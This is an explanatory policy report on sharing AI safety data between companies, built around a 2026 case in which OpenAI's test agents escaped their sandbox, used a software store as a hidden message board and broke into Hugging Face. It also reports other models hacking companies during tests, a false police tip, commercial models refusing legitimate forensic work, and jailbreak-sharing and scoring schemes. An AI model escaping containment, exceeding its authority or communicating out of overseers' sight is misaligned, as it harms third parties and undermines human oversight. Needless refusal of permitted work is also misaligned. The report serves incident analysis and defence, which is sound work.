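# Sharing AI safety data between competing developers and deployers

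## What safety data is and who holds it

Safety data is information about how AI systems fail, how attackers exploit them and how they could cause harm. It includes incident reports, near misses, vulnerabilities, test results and fixes. Much of it comes from inside companies. A developer, the organisation that trains an AI model, sees how the model behaves in training and testing. A deployer, an organisation that uses a model (often someone else's) in a product or in its own work, sees what happens once staff and customers rely on it. Both have reasons not to share this information, since disclosing a failure may help a competitor, lead to a lawsuit or show attackers a weakness they can exploit.

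Aviation and nuclear power faced a similar problem and set up permanent channels for sharing what had gone wrong. The AI industry has only begun to do so. An unusually well-documented case from the summer of 2026 illustrates the kind of information such a channel would have to carry.

### The intrusion at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which runs the leading public repository of AI models and datasets. An agent is a model that carries out a task over many steps by operating software itself. The agents were attempting ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can find and exploit security flaws, and OpenAI had turned off some safeguards to measure their full ability. OpenAI ran the test in a sandbox, an isolated environment that in principle had no route to the open internet, and nobody told the agents to leave it.

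*The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) dates the first signs to late May, when an internal OpenAI team noticed an agent using a shared software store as a message board and agents reaching the internet against the rules. On 27 June, according to the accompanying technical report, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious scanning inside the research network. The staff on call traced it to an ExploitGym run and advised that the run could continue. After an outage on 4 July, responders discovered that agents had taken administrator control of the software store, JFrog's Artifactory. The leaders of the response did not know what the message board meant. OpenAI reported the flaw behind the takeover to JFrog on 6 July and resumed testing the next day. Within two days agents had found another way out, and between 11 and 13 July they compromised parts of Hugging Face's production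 systems.

Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing whose it was. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, describes how the attacker got in and a log of more than 17,000 attacker actions. It says the company did not know which model was behind them and had told law enforcement. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, later wrote that the company had suspected a frontier lab because the agent was so sophisticated (quoted in Fox Business, *OpenAI didn't realize its agent was responsible for hack for a week*).

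On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's own data. Two days later an internal alert about unusual account activity led OpenAI to start an investigation, which at first had no apparent link to Hugging Face. On 20 July OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an account at another company, and they asked Hugging Face to replace the credentials. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them during its own response, and that its investigation had also found the name of an OpenAI server and the same storage account. OpenAI (2026) announced the next day that it was responsible.

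Reuters, in *OpenAI failed to detect rogue AI agent for days, sources say* (2026), reported that OpenAI and Hugging Face first communicated about the hack on or around 20 July, by which time Hugging Face had called the FBI. OpenAI told Reuters that the story contained several inaccuracies but did not list them. The accounts of when the companies first communicated conflict less than they seem to, because the approach on 17 July was a customer's enquiry and contained no admission.

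On 28 July, the cloud company Modal Labs confirmed that OpenAI's agents had used a service that one of its customers had left open to anyone on the internet, Axios reported in *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing* (2026). OpenAI said the same day that the incident had involved four accounts on four other services, and that it was still notifying service owners. It has not named the company whose storage account the agents used.

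What the authorities knew is harder to date. The victim informed the FBI. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* quotes no public date for OpenAI's contact with the authorities, though a company spokesperson said it had communicated with law enforcement and other government bodies. The article also found that the state's law did not require a report. State attorneys general wrote to OpenAI on 4 August, and their letter cited press reports and Hugging Face's interim findings for its facts (Iowa Attorney General, 2026). *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports that, as late as November, California's attorney general was alleging that OpenAI had withheld details of what it knew. OpenAI replied that it had published two reports and notified the organisations affected.

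The public learned about the attack in stages. On 29 July, Fortune (2026) published exact dates for the attack from a Hugging Face timeline, but was still waiting for other key dates. OpenAI included the May and June sightings in its account on 26 August, almost six weeks after the victim's first notice.

### Why no single party held the whole record

OpenAI and Hugging Face identified the attacker by comparing credentials. Before that, OpenAI had an alert but didn't know who the victim was, and Hugging Face had a victim's log but couldn't tell who the attacker was. The server name in Hugging Face's records was a clue that OpenAI was best placed to interpret.

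Investigating an incident means finding out why it happened as well as who caused it. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) sorts causes into three groups. System factors are training and design choices that predispose an agent to fail. Contextual factors are conditions at the time, such as the task, the available tools or a malicious web page. Cognitive errors are flaws in how the agent took in information, interpreted it, chose a course of action or carried it out; the term describes observable behaviour and does not imply a human-like mind. According to the paper, testing any of these explanations requires activity logs (prompts, outputs and, where it exists, the model's written reasoning), system documentation and access to the system, and details of the tools the agent used.

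Different organisations usually hold different kinds of safety data. The developer has the model, the training data and the record of changes between versions. The deployer knows what it instructed the agent to do and in what setting, and may have the most complete logs. A tool or cloud provider has records of who connected, when and with which credentials. The victim is often the first to see the damage. In the July case, OpenAI was both developer and deployer because it was using models it had trained in its own work, so the record was split between fewer organisations than if a bank or hospital had been using a model it had bought.

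Data held by the developer can overturn the first explanation of an incident. On 21 July OpenAI said that all the evidence pointed to agents hunting for the test's solutions. After studying the agents' written reasoning, it reported in August that many had obtained the right answer days earlier, but had kept attacking Hugging Face because they wrongly assumed the scoring program would check how they had got it. Hugging Face could not have learned this from the agents' 17,000 actions, even if it had reconstructed all of them.

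Public sources rarely contain this much detail. Ezell and colleagues describe EchoLeak, a flaw in the office assistant Microsoft 365 Copilot that allowed hidden instructions in an email to make the assistant reveal private information. Microsoft fixed the flaw after researchers reported it. The public advisories described what could happen but not why the assistant complied, and outsiders could not judge whether the fix was adequate without logs and a history of the assistant's defences. The main public databases of AI incidents draw largely on news articles and lack the same details. Developers also delete some records. When Ezell and colleagues wrote, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, kept customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and both Anthropic and OpenAI let approved customers opt for no retention.

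Access by invitation fills part of the gap. OpenAI let three researchers working for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, spend six days on its premises. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe the terms in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July, which left out the May sightings, and could redact anything non-public. The researchers worked from about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 agent messages and files, and OpenAI invited them back with fuller data after they pointed out gaps. They stand by their conclusions and say that, except where noted, no redaction removed anything important to those conclusions. They also admit that worry about deterring other developers from inviting investigators affected some of their judgement calls in drafting. Any organisation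 that relies on voluntary access will feel the same pressure.

### Incidents, near misses and the rest

In this report, an incident is an event in which an AI system's behaviour or use caused harm or breached a safeguard. A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. Reporting duties depend on this distinction, and official definitions draw it differently. The OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, uses "incident" only for events that lead to actual harm, such as injury, disruption of critical infrastructure or damage to property. It calls an event that could plausibly lead to such harm a "hazard".

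OpenAI's chronology includes an example of each. On 8 May an agent tried to reach the internet through Artifactory and failed, which was a near miss. On 26 May agents succeeded. That counts as an incident in this report because it breached a safeguard, but without proven harm it would be only a hazard under the OECD's definition. The July break-in harmed a third party.

Vulnerabilities are exploitable flaws in a model or, as with Artifactory, in the ordinary software around it. Test results can matter to a rival even when they seem routine. OpenAI found that none of its models had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on their message board came from those 198. Any other company running the same test could act on this finding. Safety data also includes fixes. OpenAI concluded that its system for monitoring agents' written reasoning, which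 was not running on these tests, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach.

Deployers also produce safety data. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with commercial models, the models' safeguards blocked the work because they could not distinguish an investigator's requests from an attacker's. Hugging Face switched to a model it could run on its own machines and complained to the providers. Without such reports from deployers, a developer would struggle to learn of this kind of failure.

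Near misses are the hardest kind of safety data to count. In *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien want Congress to ask AI companies how often in the past year an internal agent exceeded its authorised limits, and how many of those events anyone outside the company heard about. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had hacked three companies during security tests, after a misunderstanding with a testing partner left the test environment connected to the internet (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). The plainest argument for sharing near misses is that a developer that hears promptly of a rival's escape can check its own sandbox the same day.

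### Sharing, reporting and response

People often use "information sharing" and "incident reporting" interchangeably. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for developers whose AI models are among the most capable, argues that this confusion leads to badly designed rules. Its *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) distinguishes three activities along four dimensions.

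| | Information sharing | Incident reporting | Incident response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Continuing | After a qualifying event, within a set period | In real time, once someone has identified an incident |
| Direction | Several ways at once | One way, usually from company to authority | Varies with the event |
| Purpose | Collective learning and prevention | Awareness and oversight | Containment and repair |
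| Actors | Companies, researchers, governments | Regulators and oversight bodies | Internal teams and affected parties |

Hugging Face's call to law enforcement was incident reporting, and the exchange over credentials on 20 July was incident response. OpenAI's August publication of its lessons comes closest to sharing, but it was a single release, and the term normally means a continuing, usually voluntary exchange among peers.

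The Forum argues that near misses and early warnings should be shared through voluntary channels. It says a legal duty to report every anomaly would overwhelm authorities with low-value notices and make companies warier of volunteering information. Such a broad duty would bind the Forum's own members, so it has an interest in keeping legal triggers narrow. The July case still gives its position some support, because the May sightings would have fallen below most legal thresholds. But companies can volunteer only what someone inside has recognised as important, and at OpenAI the warning had not reached even the people running the July response.

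### What every arrangement has to settle

From here on, "exchange" means a standing arrangement with rules for submitting, analysing and circulating safety data. Proposals for exchanges often include three devices. An ISAC, or Information Sharing and Analysis Center, is a membership body through which an industry shares information about security threats. A trusted intermediary is a body without a commercial stake that receives data from rivals and returns only agreed results. A safe harbour is a legal rule that shields contributors who meet set conditions from specified penalties or liability.

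Whatever devices they use, the designers of an exchange have to decide five things:

- Who may join. The Forum has piloted its own exchange among six large companies, and Hugging Face, JFrog and Modal are not among them.
- What contributors must submit. A scope limited to grave harm would have missed everything OpenAI saw before July, while one that took in every anomaly could bury the signs that mattered.
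- What protects a contributor. Besides a safe harbour, the usual tool is de-identification, the removal of details that would reveal who submitted a report or whom it concerns. That is difficult when only a handful of companies could have had the incident.
- Who controls the data once it has left the contributor. A use restriction limits recipients to listed purposes, so that a rival's account of a failure does not become free product research.
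- How lessons return to practice. This needs a feedback loop, in which a report leads to analysis, then to a change, then to a check that the change worked.

Advocates of a closed exchange among leading developers think candour depends on a small group whose members face similar risks and make enforceable promises. Others favour a confidential exchange that includes deployers, because the companies that use the models, and those affected by them, have evidence that developers lack. A third group gives priority to reporting to authorities and the public, and doubts that companies will disclose embarrassing information unless someone can compel them to.

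Much of the disagreement is about facts, such as whether companies will report candidly without legal protection and whether competition law lets rivals share safety data. It is also about who controls pooled data, what members may use it for, how many members an exchange can admit before trust fails, and whether shared reports change what companies do.

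## The case for a closed exchange among leading developers

Supporters of a closed exchange want the companies that build the most capable models to share safety data with one another first, and with outsiders later or in a limited form. They worry most about large cyberattacks, models that help people make biological or chemical weapons, and models that act on their own against instructions. They expect these risks to appear first in the newest and strongest models, which only a handful of companies train.

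Supporters also argue that a closed exchange gets information to the people who can use it. When a developer finds a prompt that defeats its safeguards, engineers who maintain similar safeguards at a rival gain the most from hearing about it, and they need the working prompt, not a summary. The Frontier Model Forum argues that sticking to a few well-defined risks lets it put those teams in touch. It warns that under a vague mandate, an important report can fail to reach anyone because no one is assigned to receive it.

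The same detail makes the data dangerous. A collection of working jailbreaks (prompts that get past a model's safeguards) would help attackers as well as defenders, so every extra recipient adds a chance of a leak. The Forum also expects companies to hold back information if joining an exchange triggers a legal duty to report. A narrow remit may help legally too, because rivals who discuss only listed hazards look less as if they are coordinating their business.

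The case assumes that leading developers see the danger first, which is only partly right. In July 2026 Hugging Face saw the attack, but OpenAI did not recognise it as its own. A supporter could answer that this was a matter of incident response, because Hugging Face needed direct contact with OpenAI's security team that week and would have had little use for a year of bioweapons test results.

### How the Forum's agreement works

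Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. All six signed a voluntary agreement to share safety data, which the Forum made public on 28 March 2025 in *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. Preparation took about a year, during which the Forum worked with the members' experts and lawyers to settle what the agreement would cover and what legal protection it needed. The Forum also tried out some briefings, alerting counterpart researchers at other firms when Anthropic published several jailbreaks and when OpenAI published its threat reports.

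Anything a member shares under the agreement must fall into one of three categories:

- Vulnerabilities here include jailbreaks, inputs crafted to mislead the model, and data poisoning, in which someone corrupts the material a model learns from.
- Threats are attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or to manipulate it. A member might share the identity of a suspected attacker, the route of an attack or the technical traces it left.
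- Capabilities of concern are abilities that could cause harm on a large scale, such as help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, offensive hacking, and autonomy.

The agreement covers only risks particular to the most advanced models. It would not normally cover a customer-service bot that invents a refund policy, however much the mistake cost the company that deployed the bot.

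Members of the Frontier Model Forum exchange the material through a confidential channel. The Forum says its legal and technical systems protect intellectual property and keep the exchange within competition law, though it has published few details of these systems. A recipient may use what it learns only for nine purposes, which the Forum set out in May 2026.

| Permitted use | What a recipient may do |
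|---|---|
| Threat detection and security | Improve detection systems and gather intelligence on attackers and the traces they leave |
| Safe development of models | Adjust development for safety, for example by generating synthetic training data to close a known safety gap |
| Incident response | Prepare procedures and countermeasures for particular threats in advance |
| Model evaluations | Design safety tests, including automated benchmarks and red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) |
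| Safeguards | Strengthen defences against known methods of attack |
| Safety research | Advance research and enable independent evaluations |
| Safety guidance | Inform internal policies, governance and compliance procedures |
| Monitoring and detection | Improve systems that spot anomalous behaviour, unauthorised access or misuse |
| Vulnerability assessments | Find and repair weaknesses in the recipient's own systems |

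Most of these entries are explicitly limited to safety and security, but compliance is hard to observe from outside. A developer that uses a rival's report to generate training data may make its model a better product as well as a safer one. A recipient who reads that a competitor's model can now carry out a complex intrusion also learns that such a capability is within reach, and no rule can undo that. The Forum's announcement, progress update and May brief mention no audit of how recipients use the data and no penalty for misuse, and they set no minimum contribution or deadline for sharing. The members are relying on one another's good faith, which is easier among six companies than it would be in a much larger group.

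### What the first year produced

The Frontier Model Forum gave its first account of results in February 2026. According to *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, members had shared material including security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols, and this had supported their efforts to make their models safer. By May the Forum had made the stronger claim that the sharing had led to "concrete safety and security improvements across member firms".

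Neither document gives the number of items shared, the number of weaknesses repaired or the time repairs took, and neither describes a single repair. The firmer wording in May might reflect three more months of experience, but outsiders cannot check this.

One concrete result of the agreement is a set of resources the Forum developed for handling dual-use prompts, which are requests that a legitimate researcher and an attacker might both make. The resources include documents on emerging practice for what models should output and datasets for testing the models. In February, the Forum said it hoped to share more about these resources later in the year.

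Some secrecy is reasonable, since a description of a repair can reveal the flaw. Summary figures would reveal much less. The Forum could publish how many jailbreaks its members shared, what proportion also worked on a recipient's model, and the median time to a fix, although with six members even these figures might hint at who contributed what. The first year shows that rivals can set up and use a confidential channel, but without such figures it is unknown how much safer the channel made their models.

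### Who belongs, and who might

Chris Meserole, the Frontier Model Forum's executive director, named the same six members to a US House of Representatives subcommittee in June 2026 (Meserole, 2026, *Testimony of Chris Meserole*). Two months later the Forum's home page displayed only the four founders, but that is weak evidence that anyone has left. As of September, the news list on the Forum's *Publications* page recorded no departures, and no new members since May 2024. Amazon also contributed to a Forum project that appeared in November.

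A company needs more than a strong model to join the Frontier Model Forum. According to a 2024 version of the Forum's *Membership* page, it must publicly acknowledge that such models pose risks to public safety and society, and publish guidelines for evaluating and reducing those risks. It must also support outside evaluations, commit to funding the Forum's work for at least three years, and show that its safety reviews can delay or suspend a model's deployment. Supporters of a closed exchange can defend these conditions as a test of seriousness, because a company that denies the risks is unlikely to report candidly on them.

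According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Our mission*, a model qualifies as "frontier" if it outperforms every model that has been in wide use for at least 12 months. A developer several months behind the leaders could still meet this technical bar.

In February the Forum said it planned to pilot sharing with non-members, starting with other developers of advanced models, and to build more channels with governments where needed. In May it was still "working to expand" to other companies and exploring what it could appropriately share with governments. As of September, its news list showed no outside company joining. The Forum's founding mandate also covered government and civil society, so after three years the exchange is still narrower than its founders described.

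Meserole advised Congress to strengthen existing channels instead of building new ones, arguing that trusted relationships work faster than new institutions. He noted that many leading developers already have voluntary channels to the US government, including its testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He also asked for clearer guidance on what competition and export-control law lets companies share, including about distillation (training one model on another's outputs). His advice would leave the Forum's own channel central, but it also addresses the practical worry that a company in an emergency will call someone it already knows rather than a new institution.

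### A common scale for jailbreaks

A security team that receives twenty jailbreaks from other companies has to decide which to deal with first, but for most of 2026 the industry had no agreed way to rank them. Gleave describes the effect on outside researchers in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*. Gleave leads FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for many leading developers before release. Even with those contacts, FAR.AI finds that developers listen but dispute how severe a jailbreak is, set their own timetable for updating safeguards and don't guarantee that they will act.

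In November the Frontier Model Forum proposed a system for rating jailbreaks that enable cyber misuse. It grades each jailbreak by how much capability an attacker gains, how wide its scope is and how easily someone could deploy it. In *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, Ferreira (2026) likens the system to the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which security teams use for ordinary software flaws. Amazon said in a statement on the Forum's website that there had previously been no agreed method for assessing the impact of jailbreaks, although they vary widely in severity.

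The three criteria closely resemble three of the four in a draft that Anthropic published in mid-2026, when it returned its model Claude Fable 5 to service. Quartz (2026) reported that Anthropic was working on a common scale with Amazon, Microsoft and Google, all members of the Forum. The Forum's version may differ in details, but the draft shows how such a scale can work.

Under the draft, an assessor begins with capability gain, meaning how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools already available. If the answer is nowhere, scoring stops and the jailbreak gets level 0, "informational". Otherwise the assessor also scores three other things:

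- breadth, or how many different attacks the technique works for
- ease of weaponisation, or how little effort it takes to turn the technique into a working attack
- discoverability, or how easily an attacker could get hold of it

The sum determines a provisional level from 0 to 4, and each level represents a danger several times greater than the one below it. Assessors may raise the level, for example when a fix is unlikely soon, but may not lower it.

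Anthropic illustrates the first step with Log4Shell, a real flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. If a jailbreak had led a model to the flaw that month, when no other tool could find it, the jailbreak would have received a high rating. The same technique would rate zero today, even though the model's behaviour would be the same, because every scanner already detects the flaw and the attacker would gain less.

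This is also why a recipient can't just copy the sender's rating. A prompt that gets expert-level hacking from one company's model may get much less from a weaker one. But if the sender explains how it scored each criterion, the recipient can keep the scores that still apply, rescore capability gain for its own model, and add the report to its queue. A common scale would also let companies and governments discuss severity in the same terms. It would not settle Gleave's complaint, since developers could still grade reports themselves and decide when to act, but a researcher who disagreed could at least point to the criterion in dispute.

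### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other

Two companies can also share safety data without a standing body. In June and early July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's publicly available models, and both published their findings in August. Each company relaxed some of the external safeguards on its models so the other could see how the models themselves behaved. They chose their tests separately and did not aim for an exact like-for-like comparison.

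Anthropic tested four OpenAI models: GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. It used simulated situations to see whether they would flatter users, help with misuse, try to preserve themselves or try to undermine oversight. It found that o3 and o4-mini behaved about as well as its own models, or better, but that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to cooperate with harmful requests. Every model from either company except o3 showed some tendency to flatter users.

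OpenAI tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 and found that they followed a developer's instructions well when a user's instructions conflicted with them, but resisted jailbreaks less well than OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini. On questions designed to provoke invented facts, the Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the time, while o3 and o4-mini refused less often and made more errors. That finding was useful to both companies because it showed Anthropic that its models were too cautious and OpenAI that its models guessed too readily.

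The exercise is good evidence that direct competitors can test each other's models and publish unflattering results about both companies. It is weaker evidence that they would share their most sensitive data, because all the models were already on the market and neither company had to hand over a record of escapes or near misses from its own research. Pairwise testing also becomes laborious as more companies take part. The Forum's six members would need 15 such exercises for each to test every other, repeated whenever one of them released an important new model. A standing exchange could share one finding with all of them at once.

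### The planned Standards Authority

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic now want a body that would do more than share information. The idea grew out of a July 2026 proposal by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, that the United States create an organisation to test the most powerful models before release. According to eNCA's *AI giants pursue self-regulation as safety fears mount* (2026), Hassabis said that industry would probably have to provide most of the money for specialists and for the computing power that large-scale testing needs. OpenAI confirmed in mid-September that the three companies were working on a standards body.

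On 24 September The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies planned to go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch the group by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. It is tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. 李's *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* relays more of that report in Chinese, including the authority's planned functions. The authority would support outside testing before release, write rules for how developers report safety and security incidents, spell out how companies should carry out their existing voluntary promises, and accredit independent auditors.

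The model is FINRA, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, through which US brokerage firms regulate themselves. The analogy is incomplete because FINRA operates under a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, and most firms that sell securities to the American public have to belong to FINRA. It can fine or expel members, and expulsion can end a firm's business. An AI authority without government backing would have these powers only if its members granted them by contract, and a member that disliked a ruling could leave.

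The companies had wanted a federal version. Stan (2026) reports in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that the plan stalled when a draft White House order didn't win enough support inside the administration. 李 adds that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia had publicly opposed it, and that the White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before the government became more involved.

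As far as public reporting shows, the authority was still a plan in early December 2026. In September the working group had not decided whether the authority would run tests itself or how it would divide that work with CAISI, which some members thought had too few resources for the job. The membership rules were also undecided, and nobody had set out the authority's enforcement powers. The group was considering well-known people for the senior posts but had not yet approached some of them. Meta and many developers of open-source models were not expected to be among the first companies assessed, though any of them could come under the standards later if their models became capable enough. If that holds, Meta would exchange safety data with the founders through the Forum without initially being subject to the incident-reporting rules the founders had written.

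### The objection that the firms would police themselves

Critics of both bodies object that the companies with the most to hide would decide what to disclose. Representatives of the member companies make up the Forum's board, and members' fees pay for its work. The Forum also wrote the only public assessment of its first year. The planned authority would go further, since its founders would help write the standards they had to meet. Senator Bernie Sanders called in September for "binding international safety rules, not voluntary standards from the industry", eNCA reported. Separately, the head of the Canadian developer Cohere has accused the leading American companies of forming a "cartel".

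The companies' record gives the critics some support. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that five leading developers had published fuller safety frameworks as legal deadlines approached, but that these had "weak teeth". Some lacked numerical thresholds, genuinely independent audits or a clear statement of who decides. The institute campaigns for stricter control of AI, but any reader can check the frameworks for these gaps. In the September reporting, someone who had worked with the Forum took the more cynical view that companies and policymakers sometimes set up a new body to answer public worry, whether or not it solves the problem.

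Defenders of the Forum can reply that the objection mistakes its purpose, because the Forum's own scheme assigns oversight to incident reporting rather than to sharing among peers. Engineers at a rival company can repair a flaw they have been shown without having the power to punish. They also understand the systems well enough to notice when an account of a failure is implausible, which a new regulator might not. The defence of the planned authority is more practical. The federal version has stalled, and the authority's founders can argue that common rules for testing and incident reports are better than none while the federal government decides. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has said that accidents are unavoidable and that the industry should have "a great culture of transparent reporting about them".

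The reply is fairly convincing for the exchange. A channel between engineers can do good without policing anyone, as long as nobody presents it as a substitute for oversight. The reply is much less convincing for the Standards Authority, which would reportedly do some of the work of a regulator. Accrediting the auditors who will examine its founders and deciding which incidents the founders must report are both forms of policing. The founders could answer part of the objection by giving outsiders a majority on the board and making the rules binding by contract. They could also publish the number of reports received and what followed from them, which the Forum has yet to do for its own exchange.

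## The case for a confidential exchange open to deployers

The Frontier Model Forum's exchange leaves out Hugging Face, JFrog and Modal, three companies affected by the July 2026 attack. People who favour a wider exchange cite cases like this. They think AI systems fail mostly in use, so an exchange without deployers, tool providers and victims will miss much of the evidence and cannot warn those exposed.

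A developer supplies an AI agent's model. The deployer, often with other suppliers, adds the harness (the software through which the model observes its surroundings and uses tools), the agent's login credentials, the limits on what it may touch, and the monitoring. In *AI security has to be built in the open*, the Open Secure AI Alliance argues that security depends on all these parts together, but that debate about AI safety has concentrated on the model. A well-behaved model with too powerful a login can do damage that no developer's test would reveal, and the deployer's logs will hold the fullest record of it. Uber's monitoring system, for example, covers more than 200,000 agent sessions a day and reconstructs what happened from the first prompt to the outcome, according to NVIDIA's *AI Leaders Propose SAFE Guidelines for Cybersecurity Transparency*.

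One argument for the exchange is that a single flaw usually affects many products, so a warning needs to reach many companies. *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (Longpre, Appel et al., 2025) observes that outside researchers who find a flaw often tell nobody, or tell one developer but not the other affected companies. It proposes a Disclosure Coordination Center that would send each report, in a standard format, to everyone it concerns. The six members of the Forum can warn one another and their own customers, but they have no shared way to warn a hospital that runs a different company's model through the same faulty tool.

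The claim that most AI failures appear once models are in use is plausible but hard to check, because nobody counts failures across companies. The incidents that prompted the leading proposal for a wider exchange don't settle it, because OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents escaped during the developers' own security tests. Those incidents make a strong case for admitting victims and tool providers, but a weaker one for admitting every company that has bought an AI model.

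### The Shared AI Findings Exchange

According to SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026), the alliance began on 27 July 2026 with about two dozen members and had more than 120 by 4 August. Its members include Nvidia and security companies such as Cisco and CrowdStrike, as well as large deployers such as BlackRock, Capital One and Visa. In its early work, the alliance mostly released free security tools.

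On 4 August the alliance proposed the Shared AI Findings Exchange, or SAFE, through the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source software projects. Contributors from Nvidia, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face and the software company Red Hat led the drafting. They published the proposal as a request for comments, a draft that anyone can criticise or propose changes to.

Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) quotes the draft on who could take part: deployers, developers, cloud and tool providers, independent researchers, operators of critical infrastructure and others. Government agencies could attend as "non-controlling observers". Members would agree to report an incident in which an AI system does any of the following:

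- gets into or exploits another organisation's system without authorisation
- breaches confidential information
- keeps probing a live system after the agent's operator suspects that the activity is unauthorised

Members would also report certain near misses. Under the draft, "intent does not determine whether an event is reportable", and a company must report an event even if it believed the environment was a simulation. That rule would cover the security tests in which Anthropic's models hacked three companies.

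These three triggers concern security, so an agent that gives a patient the wrong dose would not meet any of them. SAFE would therefore collect only some of the failures that deployers see, and perhaps not the most common ones.

After a reportable event, a member would have to preserve nine categories of evidence, including the prompts, the trace of the agent's steps, its tool calls, its identity, permissions and credentials, and any human approvals. Much of this passes through the harness, which Justin Boitano of Nvidia compared to an aircraft's flight recorder in an interview with Axios. A deployer that runs its own harness could supply such evidence without the developer's help.

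SAFE's reviewers would then examine each layer of the system, from the model and its safeguards to monitoring, human operations and outside suppliers. The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) describes the aim as learning instead of blame or enforcement. Reviewers would look for failures that recur across members and recommend controls that other organisations could adopt and verify. Where appropriate, SAFE would publish tests, detection rules and model configurations along with written guidance. The draft calls for independent governance that represents each kind of participant, so that no vendor or part of the industry controls the findings. The same process would apply to open and proprietary systems.

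The draft gives members a series of deadlines, which Axios and Cybersecurity Dive reported.

| Deadline | What the member does | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| As soon as possible | Warns of the incident | Affected organisations |
| 72 hours | Gives notice of a credible data exposure | Customers |
| Four business days | Files an initial confidential report | SAFE |
| 30 days | Publishes a preliminary factual report, subject to security, legal and investigative constraints | The public |
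| 90 days | Gives an update on repairs | SAFE's process for following up the incident |

Deadlines can't help until someone notices the event. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a model that sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July while Anthropic was testing it. Anthropic detected the tip in late September and told the police in early October. Even a strict duty to warn the recipient would have shortened only the brief gap between detection and warning. The requirement to keep evidence may matter more, because it gives investigators something to examine when an event is discovered late.

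### One near miss, from report to guidance

In a hypothetical case, an insurer uses an AI agent to settle claims for car repairs. The agent runs on a model from a leading developer and has an ordinary login to a repair network's booking system. When it cannot open an invoice, it searches a shared folder, finds an administrator's password that someone at the repair network left in a spreadsheet, and tries to log in with it. The login fails and no one is harmed, but only because the password has expired.

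A monitoring tool flags the failed login. The insurer stops the agent and saves its prompts, trace, tool calls and permissions before they are routinely deleted. It warns the repair network, which takes down the spreadsheet and checks for other exposed passwords. The insurer doesn't have to notify customers within 72 hours, because it has no credible sign that anyone's data leaked. If near misses have the same deadline as incidents, the insurer's confidential report reaches SAFE by Friday.

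SAFE's reviewers find four problems in the incident, but they can't tell from a single report which is the main lesson. The model treated a password it had found as a legitimate way to finish the job. The harness allowed the login attempt. The monitoring tool caught a failed login but would have ignored a successful one. The repair network's staff had stored a password where others could read it.

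They then find two similar reports, one from a bank and one from a hospital group. The three organisations used different models and suppliers, but in each case the agent could use any credential it could read, a pattern none of them could have seen alone. SAFE publishes guidance, without naming the contributors, that a harness should accept only credentials issued to the agent it runs. It adds a detection rule for logins under any other identity and a test that plants a fake password to see whether an agent takes it.

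Within 30 days the insurer decides whether a public report is appropriate. For a near miss with no victims, it may reasonably decide that SAFE's anonymous guidance is enough. By day 90 it reports that it has changed its harness and that the agent no longer gets through with the planted password, a test other members can also run.

The remaining question is why training produced a model that would use someone else's password, and only the model's developer can investigate it. If the developer belongs to SAFE, the reviewers can ask it to take part. Otherwise they can send it a warning, but they have no agreement that it will reply. The insurer has blocked one way for this failure to happen, but the model may try others.

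### Legal risk, independence and the missing developers

The 2025 paper *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* identifies seven features of a reporting system: its goal, who sends and receives reports, which types of incident it covers, whether harm must have occurred, how it enforces reporting, whether reporters are anonymous, and what happens after a report is made. SAFE's draft is fairly specific about most of these, and weakest on enforcement and on protection for those who report.

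The draft contains no safe harbour. TinyFish's *Flight recorders without immunity* points out that it expressly preserves the legal rights of regulators and affected parties. A claimant's lawyer could therefore ask a court for the logs the company kept under SAFE. In the example, the insurer would create a careful record of its own agent trying to break into a business partner's system, so its lawyers might well advise it to report as little as possible.

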